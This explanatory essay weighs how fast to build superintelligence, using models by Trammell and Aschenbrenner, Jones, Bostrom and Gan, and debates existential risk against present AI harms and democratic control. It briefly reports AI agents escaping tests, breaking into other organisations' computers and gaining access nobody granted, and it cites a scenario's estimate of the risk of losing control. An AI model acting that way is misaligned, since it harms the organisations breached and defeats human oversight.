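Suppose building superintelligence today would carry a 10% transition risk, success would end all other existential dangers, and those dangers carry a combined risk of 0.2% a year. Building it now gives humanity a 90% chance of survival. If people wait 20 years, they have about a 96% chance of surviving until then (0.998²⁰), so the delay adds about a 4% risk. Waiting therefore lowers the total risk only if the transition risk falls below about 6.3%, because 0.961 × (1 − 0.063) is about 0.90.

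| Annual risk from other dangers | Chance of surviving a 20-year delay | Transition risk must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 99.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.2% | 96.1% | 6.3% |
| 0.5% | 90.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.6% | 88.7% | No reduction is enough |

If other dangers carry a risk above about 0.53% a year, the delay does more harm than good even if it makes superintelligence perfectly safe. Waiting is easier to justify when superintelligence would be riskier today. If it would carry a 50% risk today and other dangers carry 0.2% a year, 20 years of work would only have to bring the risk from superintelligence below 48% for the delay to lower the total risk.

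The calculation also assumes that a safe superintelligence would remove every other danger. If those dangers would continue at the same rate with or without it, waiting would not increase them, and any reduction in the transition risk would lower the total risk.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) tried to put realistic figures on this trade-off. He guessed that superintelligence would carry a 50% risk if it arrived immediately and that each year of alignment research would reduce that risk by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he put the combined risk from nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural disasters at only 0.003% a year. On those figures, delay is clearly worthwhile.

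Engineered pandemics and other future technologies make the comparison closer. Ord's estimates for them add up to about 8% over a century, or roughly 0.09% a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is still much less than one percentage point, but the risk may be very uneven from year to year, and nobody has measured the benefit of a year's alignment research. McAleese therefore favours delaying other dangerous technologies too, and doubts that a delay of hundreds of years would be wise.

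### Could faster growth make people safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the most developed argument for a faster pace. It begins with a world in which annual risk depends only on the level of technology. If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level and face half the accumulated risk. This holds even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one, provided people will pass through them anyway.

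That argument gives no reason to expect later levels to be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can sacrifice some consumption for safety. They use two main equations:

- Consumption: C = A × x
- Annual risk: δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here A is the level of technology, which grows at a steady rate g, and x is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy rather than give up for safety. The constant δ̄ sets the overall level of risk, α measures how quickly technology raises it, and β measures how strongly a sacrifice lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than both α and 1, so a society can always reduce risk by spending all its new wealth on safety.

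The result depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the last, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling. Rich people then gain little from consuming more but still have a lot to lose by dying, so they become willing to give up consumption for safety. Annual risk rises with technology and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a theory that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop.

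In the long run, annual risk falls at a rate of g(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1), and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1. In the model's main example, technology grows at 2% a year (g), α is 1, β is 2 and γ is 1.5, so risk eventually falls by only 0.4% a year. Today's risk is set at about 0.1% a year to match an earlier estimate, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%.

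Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, but the gain is small. It would disappear if the technology that made the jump possible carried a one-off extinction risk of more than about 1.1%, and most of the estimates for AI are higher than that.

The example also requires society to give up most of its consumption growth for safety. Technology grows by 2% a year, but consumption eventually grows by only 0.8%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. They think this leaves out a lot of relevant spending and regulation, but real governments are probably still far from the ideal one in the model.

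Transition risk makes the effect of speed less certain. Suppose annual risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. The total risk from a given amount of progress is then proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, but if ζ is 2, perhaps because regulators cannot cope with many new technologies at once, doubling the speed doubles the total risk.

Good policy can offset some of this. Sewage monitoring protects against every laboratory at once, so it is better value when more experiments are under way. Safety equipment doesn't become better value in this way if each laboratory has to buy its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster progress could raise or lower transition risk, and that stopping altogether would avoid that risk.

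They also give an example in which faster growth reduces the chance of long-term survival from a positive figure to zero. In this example, protection improves with time rather than with technology or wealth, so faster technological progress can outpace it. Treaties and trust between rival governments may well improve in this way, since they take years to build however fast laboratories work.

Rivalry between countries also weakens the argument. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that a country that fears conquest may spend money on dangerous weapons no matter how rich its people are. Some of the world's richest countries have nuclear arsenals, which supports this objection.

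In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make the more limited claim that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Under this claim, growth could still be too fast.

### The time of perils

Anyone who wants to hurry through a dangerous period must believe that a safer one will follow. Writers on existential risk call the dangerous period the "time of perils", a phrase associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan.

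Ord defended the idea in *The Precipice*. He put the total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, compared with one in 10,000 from natural causes. In his view, humanity gained the power to destroy itself before it had the wisdom or institutions to control that power. Such a high risk cannot last long, because at one in six per century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries. But Ord thinks people could learn to control the risk and keep it low permanently, since they cause most of it.

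The first part of this argument shows that humanity will either reduce the risk or eventually succumb to it, but not which is more likely. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad criticises supporters of the time of perils hypothesis for mostly asserting it without a strong defence. Harris (2023) summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute.

Thorstad shows how much the value of reducing the risk depends on this assumption. If the risk stays at one in six every century, humanity can expect to survive about five more centuries, and eliminating this century's risk would add only one. If the risk instead falls to one in 10,000 after this century, eliminating this century's risk would add about 1,700 centuries. People who believe that the present danger is very high, and that reducing it has astronomical value, therefore need to explain why the danger will end.

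The case for faster progress depends just as much on the assumption that a safe period is coming. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that without one, catastrophe is certain in the long run, and faster growth may only bring it closer. A civilisation that stopped advancing at a risk of 0.1% a year would last 1,000 years on average, compared with 200 years for one that advanced to a permanent risk of 0.5%. In their model, risk might fall because people will pay for safety as they get richer. This is an answer to Thorstad, but it depends on governments acting on that preference despite rivalry and short political terms.

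### Stagnation and inevitability

If the safe period is real, stopping too early could be disastrous. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without a rope. The climber will eventually tire if they stay still, and has to reach the top to be safe. A society that stopped inventing after it had learned to engineer pathogens, but before it had good defences, would remain in danger every year. If the annual risk of catastrophe were 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 63%.

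Before he worked on the model with Trammell, Aschenbrenner made a similar case in *The Risks of Stagnation*, where he wrote that "it is growth that leads to safety". But his original model also included cases in which no policy could prevent an eventual catastrophe, because danger grew quickly with the size of the economy and research soon ran out of useful ideas.

These arguments are strongest against a permanent halt. At the same 0.1% a year, a five-year pause would add about 0.5 percentage points to the risk, so a modest improvement in safety could justify it.

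Even if superintelligence is certain to arrive eventually, such choices can affect when it arrives. The largest AI models require data centres costing billions of dollars, so building them depends on decisions to fund them. Some people think these choices hardly matter because progress is inevitable. Different inventors have often reached the same idea at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for instance, filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. This suggests that stopping one inventor rarely stops an invention once the necessary science and materials exist, but it is much weaker evidence that an invention will arrive if nobody pays for it.

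MacAskill takes stagnation seriously because progress depends on a continuing supply of researchers. Jones and three other economists found in 2020 that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, so that supply may eventually shrink. AI makes stagnation less likely if it can do the work those researchers would have done.

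### How much risk would be worth taking?

A person could agree that faster AI development increases the risk of extinction and still think the benefits justify that risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk a society should accept in return for faster growth and longer lives.

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% annual risk of extinction. Society should use it until v(c) = g/δ, where g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk, and v(c) is the value people place on a year of life divided by what they consume in a year. For an average American, Jones puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000 and annual consumption at $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. Since g/δ is 10, society should continue until greater wealth raises v(c) to 10.

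When γ is 1, society should stop using the AI after 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. When γ is 2, people value extra wealth much less, so society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, g/δ is only 5, and society should not use the AI at all. A small disagreement about risk can therefore determine whether the best policy is decades of rapid growth or an immediate halt.

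In his second model, society takes a one-off risk when it adopts AI and, if it survives, grows faster permanently. AI may also cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The largest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is welfare after a successful adoption.

| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
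|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Jones's equations reproduce all of these figures. With γ at 2, for example, welfare is 325 units without AI and about 341.7 with 10% growth, so the largest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Even infinite consumption raises this only to 7.1%, because wellbeing has an upper limit. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more, because the gain is then in years of life, which is also what people are risking.

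The figures of 25–30% would be alarming as policy advice. They depend on AI halving the death rate, and they compare adopting it now with never having it. If the same medical advances could come from specialised AI, or from a safer system ten years later, people would have much less reason to take the risk. Jones acknowledges that waiting for better safety may be the best choice. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by letting society pause to work on safety. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found a pause was best under some assumptions.

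Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. He notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for developing superintelligence faster than many of his readers expected. He compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He thinks superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

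He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. Building it would then raise their life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is 42, more than the 40 they have now. If success added only 20 years, the chance would have to be below 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching immediately and never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research, waiting is often better. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. A long wait is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly and hardly worthwhile if it improves very slowly. He suggests reaching advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

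Bostrom's conclusions depend largely on whose interests he counts. He deliberately considers only people who are already alive, and says in the introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has left out the aim of minimising existential risk. In his simple model, someone with a life expectancy of 40 years has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so waiting one year is worthwhile only if it cuts a 10% AI risk to below about 8%. If the only concern were humanity's survival, and other dangers threatened it with a 0.2% risk each year, cutting the AI risk to 9.8% would be enough.

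The 2.5% figure also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Fewer than 1% of the world's people die each year, because most are not yet old. A rule that adds up expected years of life would also justify killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would reject that, which suggests that they care about more than the average length of a life. In *Full Speed Ahead*, the AI risk writer Olle Häggström calls the position he takes Bostrom to be defending "abhorrent".

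### Careful techno-optimism

Techno-optimists believe that technology is central to making the world good. Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* defines techno-optimism as the view that good prevails over bad and that technology helps to ensure this. An optimist might think this is already true, or expect it to become true later. Some treat a good future as certain, while others think it is only possible and will take hard work.

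Danaher rejects the stronger versions of technological optimism. An optimist has to establish how the world is changing, explain which values matter, and show that the good outweighs the bad because of technology. Nobody knows enough to do all this for the distant future. But Danaher thinks a modest version may be defensible if it relies on human effort. Believing that a good future is possible may encourage people to work for it and so make it more likely.

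Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to study and promote progress, similarly thinks technology can make people safer when they deliberately design it to do so, but often creates risks when they are pursuing other goals, such as speed or power. He opposes slowing progress in general because most risky technologies are also valuable.

Crawford admits that people have often failed to foresee technology's dangers or to act on good warnings. When X-rays were new, people worried that men would use them to look through women's clothes, but not that they could cause burns and cancer. Alexander Fleming warned early on that bacteria could become resistant to antibiotics, but doctors still greatly overprescribed them. Crawford accepts that learning from accidents will not work for existential risks, so his optimism depends on people becoming much better at prevention.

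These views are compatible with strict regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise say that their model does not support opposition to heavy AI regulation, because faster growth lowers risk in the model partly by bringing such regulation sooner. In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the minister and economist Andrew Leigh is mainly concerned with which technologies growth produces. Companies have little reason to provide safety that the market doesn't reward, so speeding up the whole economy may speed up dangerous work more than protection.

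### What happens when AI speeds up research?

Models of steady growth fit 2026 less well than they fit the past. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) distinguishes AI that helps make goods from AI that helps make ideas. If AI produces ideas that lead to better AI, growth can accelerate.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument relies on people becoming rich enough to want more safety. But AI may increase dangerous knowledge before it makes most people richer, and a government would then face the new dangers without the extra wealth that was supposed to pay for protection. AI has already helped to solve famous mathematical problems and find weaknesses in codes, while the large rise in programmers' activity has led to a much smaller rise in finished software.

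AI also speeds up some kinds of work more than others. It can test a mathematical idea or a piece of software in minutes, but a vaccine trial still has to wait for people's immune systems to respond, and diplomats still need time to negotiate. This resembles the case in which technology speeds up and gets ahead of protection, which keeps improving at the same rate each year.

Governments may also have far less time to react. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, annual risk takes about 35 years to double while it is rising. Gan considers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. The period is based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*. Research becomes 28 times as fast, and the monthly danger doubles about every ten weeks. Three-quarters of the total danger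 falls in the last three months, so a policy that took a year to design could easily arrive too late.

At full speed, the risk of losing control in this scenario is 75%. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with safety research continuing at its usual level, cuts it to 40%. The pause adds little danger because the early AI is relatively weak. But if the research during the pause produced no useful safety knowledge, the total risk would rise slightly, to about 76%.

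Gan finds that a company could do better by putting all its computing power into safety research for a year and then resuming development. Because its computing power would have quadrupled by then, it could develop AI at the original pace with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This would reduce the risk to about 8%, even if safety research were only 69% as productive as in the main scenario. Customers would lose about 13% of the value of the company's services over five years.

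These results show how a delay could reduce the risk, but they are not evidence that it would. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the 12-month pause would produce the AI Futures Project's guess of 40%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

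## Should existential risks take priority over present harms, and who decides?

Safety research, pandemic defences and delays to AI all use money and attention that could go to people suffering now. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, and employers already use software that may reject applicants unfairly. Some people would still put existential risks first because so many lives are at stake. Some critics doubt their calculations, while others question their right to choose for everyone.

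### The case from people now alive

About 8 billion people are alive today, so a precaution that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. It would almost certainly make no difference, but there is a tiny chance that it would save everyone, so nobody could ever identify 8,000 people it saved.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, show that the case for prioritizing existential risks does not depend on future generations. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. Combining Ord's estimates for AI (10%), nuclear war (5%) and engineered pandemics (3%), they put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people at about 17% over the next century. If the risk is steady, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe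 in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

A programme that reduced that 1% to 0.999% would save about 3,400 of the 340 million Americans in expectation. American agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million, so the programme would be worth at least $34 billion. If Ord's estimates were ten times too high, it would still be worth $3.4 billion, without counting anyone outside the United States.

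A programme can pass this test and still be a worse use of money than another. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* compares charitable projects only by their effects on people alive today. It estimates that saving a life costs about $375 through work on AI risk, $1,000 through work on biological risk, and $4,500 through global health projects such as malaria nets. But these figures depend on how much risk each dollar removes, which is very hard to measure. The essay also cites an estimate that $250 billion would reduce biological risk by 1%. If that means a hundredth of Ord's 3%, the money would save 2.4 million lives at about $104,000 each. An American agency should readily approve spending at that rate, but a charity trying to save as many lives as possible would buy malaria nets instead.

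### What future people add

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

Cremer and Kemp quote a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 10 billion future lives in expectation, over a million times the 8,000 present lives it saves. Existential risk would then take priority even if the money reduced risk by far less than its supporters expect.

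The same arithmetic can justify terrible policies. If cutting the risk by one in ten billion is worth a million future lives, a government might let 900,000 living people die to achieve it. Shulman and Thornley say the argument "overshoots" and no democratic government could adopt it. They want people who care about the distant future to support ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Those people could also try to persuade voters to pay for extra measures, such as refuges to help civilisation recover.

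Some people reject the premise that it matters whether future people exist. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that no one is wronged by never existing. Someone who agrees can still want to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive today.

Counting future people may also strengthen the case for preventing disasters smaller than extinction. Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?* that recovery depends on how many children the survivors have. If a pandemic killed half of humanity and the population permanently stayed at half its expected size, the pandemic would prevent half as many future lives as extinction would. If such a pandemic were also ten times as likely as extinction, governments would have more reason to worry about the pandemic.

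### Doubts about the arithmetic

Cremer and Kemp object that expected value is least reliable when nobody knows the probabilities, and that precise-looking numbers can hide guesses and moral choices. In the 2022 tournament, for example, forecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed about eightfold.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. Their search ended in September 2024, so it missed the agents that escaped from tests in 2026 and most of the evidence about what current models can do.

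Price (2023) replies in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. In 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger warned against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and all seven crew members died. NASA's managers had aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. Price suggests that the risk from a technology that could kill everyone should be no higher than the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at roughly one in 10 million.

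This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore AI risk until somebody proves it. But it does not show how much to spend, and without some lower limit, governments following it would have to prepare for every disaster anyone can imagine.

Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. If there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, the offer is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation, so you should apparently hand it over. Cremer and Kemp suggest ignoring dangers that fall below some threshold of plausibility. That would rule out the wizard's offer, but it could also rule out a thousand separate dangers of one in a million each, which together add up to about 0.1%.

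The risk from AI is well above any sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities, since even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about one in 260. Pascal's mugging is a greater problem when someone claims that a project with almost no chance of success deserves unlimited money because trillions of future lives depend on it.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad accepts the expected-value method but argues that a continuing danger limits the value of reducing the risk now. Let v be the value of one century of human life, and r the chance of extinction in each century. If both stay the same forever, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. When r is 20%, that is 4v. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% raises the value to 4.1v, a gain of only 0.1v.

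The gain is larger if later centuries are better than this one, perhaps because more people are alive and their lives are happier. But most of that extra value disappears if the risk stays high, because humanity will probably not survive to enjoy it. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Value of later centuries | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
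| Stays the same | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Rises in proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Rises with the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |

If existential risk stays high, the case for reducing it for the sake of future generations is weaker. The case based on people alive today is much less affected, because cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would still save about 160 million of them in expectation.

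### Who gets to choose?

Even if everyone agreed on the probabilities, someone would have to decide which futures count as losses and what people should give up to avoid them. Cremer and Kemp think a small and unusual group has had too much say in these decisions. They call the dominant outlook in existential risk research "techno-utopian" and trace it to three beliefs: people should explore ways of becoming more than human, the best world has the greatest total wellbeing, and effects on the distant future often matter most. They doubt that many people hold all three. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes the second belief. The field also gets much of its money from a few very rich donors.

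Cremer and Kemp accept that most people want to avoid extinction, so they criticize the proposed remedies more than the goal. They complain that Ord, in *The Precipice*, treats AI as the largest risk but recommends research into making it safe, instead of recommending moratoriums or asking the public. They also doubt that governments could control the order in which technologies arrive more easily than they could ban the dangerous ones. Their democratic objection therefore offers AI companies little support.

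Emergency measures can be dangerous too. Forty-five days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's powers of surveillance and detention. Fear of a sudden nuclear war led the country to give the president alone the power to launch its weapons. Cremer and Kemp cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters when governments had more emergency powers, after allowing for the size of the disaster. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to doubt that such powers save lives.

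Cremer and Kemp are especially worried by a proposal in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. To stop individuals from using a technology that could destroy civilisation, Bostrom imagined making everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Officers could send police or drones if they saw something suspicious. Bostrom recognised that a tyrant could misuse this system. Cremer and Kemp think that recommending such measures on the basis of a thought experiment could help create a dystopia.

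Some advocates of democratic control would put proposals to citizens' assemblies and then to a wider public vote. They argue that groups with varied ways of thinking make fewer mistakes, and that voters are unlikely to accept policies that could kill many of them. The lay panel that reviewed recombinant DNA work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1976 is encouraging evidence that ordinary people can judge a technical risk. But a citizens' assembly in one country cannot represent the rest of the world, let alone people not yet born.

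### Who defines the risk, and who benefits?

Writers on responsible innovation raise a related objection. Jack Stilgoe, one of the scholars who devised the 2013 framework, and Andrew Maynard discussed it in a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* (2017). Maynard defined risk as a threat to anything people value, including their jobs and beliefs, and said companies tend to choose narrower definitions that suit them. The maker of a very expensive drug might call it low-risk because it has few side effects, and ignore that hardly anyone can afford it.

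Stilgoe added that innovators let society discuss the risks but decide for themselves who will benefit. Engineers working on self-driving cars, for example, liked to debate whom a car should hit in an unavoidable crash, because they could treat this as a problem for an algorithm. He thought it more important to ask what kind of transport system the cars would create. He saw the same habit of treating problems as technical in discussions of superintelligence. The usual answer there was "more AI not less AI", and people expected it to come from engineers rather than politicians.

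Some of this is out of date. The Future of Life Institute now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and MIRI's researchers want much less AI. Maynard also thought it made little sense to spend millions on a hypothetical threat from superintelligence at the expense of problems such as biased algorithms. That was easier to argue in 2017, before AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. But Stilgoe's point still applies to AI companies, which warn about the danger and offer their own research as a large part of the solution.

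People who favour restraint have a strong reply to the democratic objection. If halting AI without the public's consent is undemocratic, so is continuing to develop it without that consent. A company that trains a more dangerous model puts people in every country at risk without asking them, and many of those people tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

Consent cannot require unanimity, because one objector could then block both a halt and further development. A workable arrangement would have specialists estimate the risks and the public decide, through assemblies or elected governments, how much risk to accept and who should bear the burden. Poorer countries have had little influence so far. Jecker and colleagues describe a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, in which the United States and Britain accounted for more than a third of the principles and no African or South American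 country was represented.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Jecker and colleagues also argue that dramatic warnings about extinction distract from harms that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the same complaint. Money and attention are limited, and a company that warns about a future superintelligence can look responsible while avoiding questions about its current products. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the feared result as "deferred justice", in which people who suffer discrimination must wait until someone has dealt with a speculative danger. For poorer countries, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* gives the example of misinformation in Kenya, which was a problem even before modern chatbots.

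Swoboda and colleagues break the claim into several supposed effects of talk about extinction, including more investment in AI and more influence for technology executives, and find little evidence that such talk causes them. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms.

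The amount of attention people give to AI may not be fixed. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, suggests that warnings about extinction could make people more interested in all of AI's effects. He cites a small body of early evidence, including a 2023 experiment in which people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of action on present harms. Häggström works mainly on AI safety, so he is not a neutral observer, but the claim that these warnings distract from present harms needs evidence.

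The best evidence about individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. The samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

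The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they even raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. All the groups in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

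In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. No such drop appeared in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

These experiments are good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a finance minister must choose between them. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, and years of alarming coverage might have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

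There is less evidence about institutions. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined news coverage in 27 countries and found that existential risk was a small part of it. The evidence from legislation is mixed. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests for the largest AI models and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The bill would not have helped people denied loans by biased software. However, the legislature also passed several laws against deepfakes, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047. Nobody knows whether the legislature would have done more about present harms if fewer people had been worried about extinction.

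### Where the two agendas agree

Researchers on the two sides seldom discuss each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to classify 3,555 papers, about half on AI ethics and half on AI safety. They found that 95.4% did not seriously engage with the other field, and only 59 papers made a real attempt to connect the two. Yet researchers in both fields worry about secretive companies, results that nobody can reproduce and weak regulation.

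People concerned about present harms and people concerned about existential risks both have reasons to support audits. An auditor with full access to a model could test whether it marks down women's job applications and whether it helps people to make pathogens. The tests are different, but the auditor needs the same legal right to examine the model and publish the results. Research into how models reach their decisions could also help to reveal prejudice and deception.

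Liability also helps address both present harms and existential risks, up to a point. A company that must compensate people for stolen medical records has a reason to control its agents better. But no court could award damages after extinction, and a company cannot pay more than it is worth. Liability therefore works best when the faults that could cause a catastrophe cause smaller harms first.

Incident reporting may be the easiest measure for both sides to support. A law that required companies to report incidents like the Australian Medicare breach within days, rather than months, would help protect patients' privacy. It would also give investigators early evidence that agents were gaining access nobody had granted them.

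### Where they conflict

The two agendas conflict more sharply over open release. If a company lets people download a model, independent researchers can examine it for bias, and a hospital in a poor country can adapt it to local needs without depending on a foreign supplier. But users can also remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall it. Regulators could reduce the conflict by restricting only models with especially dangerous abilities, though those models may also be the most useful.

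Secrecy is another source of conflict. Publishing the details of a model's skill at hacking or virology may help an attacker, but withholding them forces the public to trust the company. Cremer and Kemp warn that secrecy about nuclear weapons weakened democratic control and may have done little to stop the weapons from spreading. Independent reviewers can see confidential evidence and publish their conclusions, as METR has done, but their review protects the public much less if the company can decide what they see or redact what they write.

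The conflict over surveillance may be the hardest to resolve. Many people who work on present harms want to stop the police from using AI to watch vulnerable groups, while some proposals for preventing extinction would require much more monitoring. How serious the conflict is depends largely on what the authorities monitor. They can inspect data centres and screen orders for synthetic DNA without learning much about most people's lives. But if someone could make a pandemic virus at home with ordinary equipment, those checks might not be enough, and governments would have to decide how far to intrude on people's privacy to find that person.
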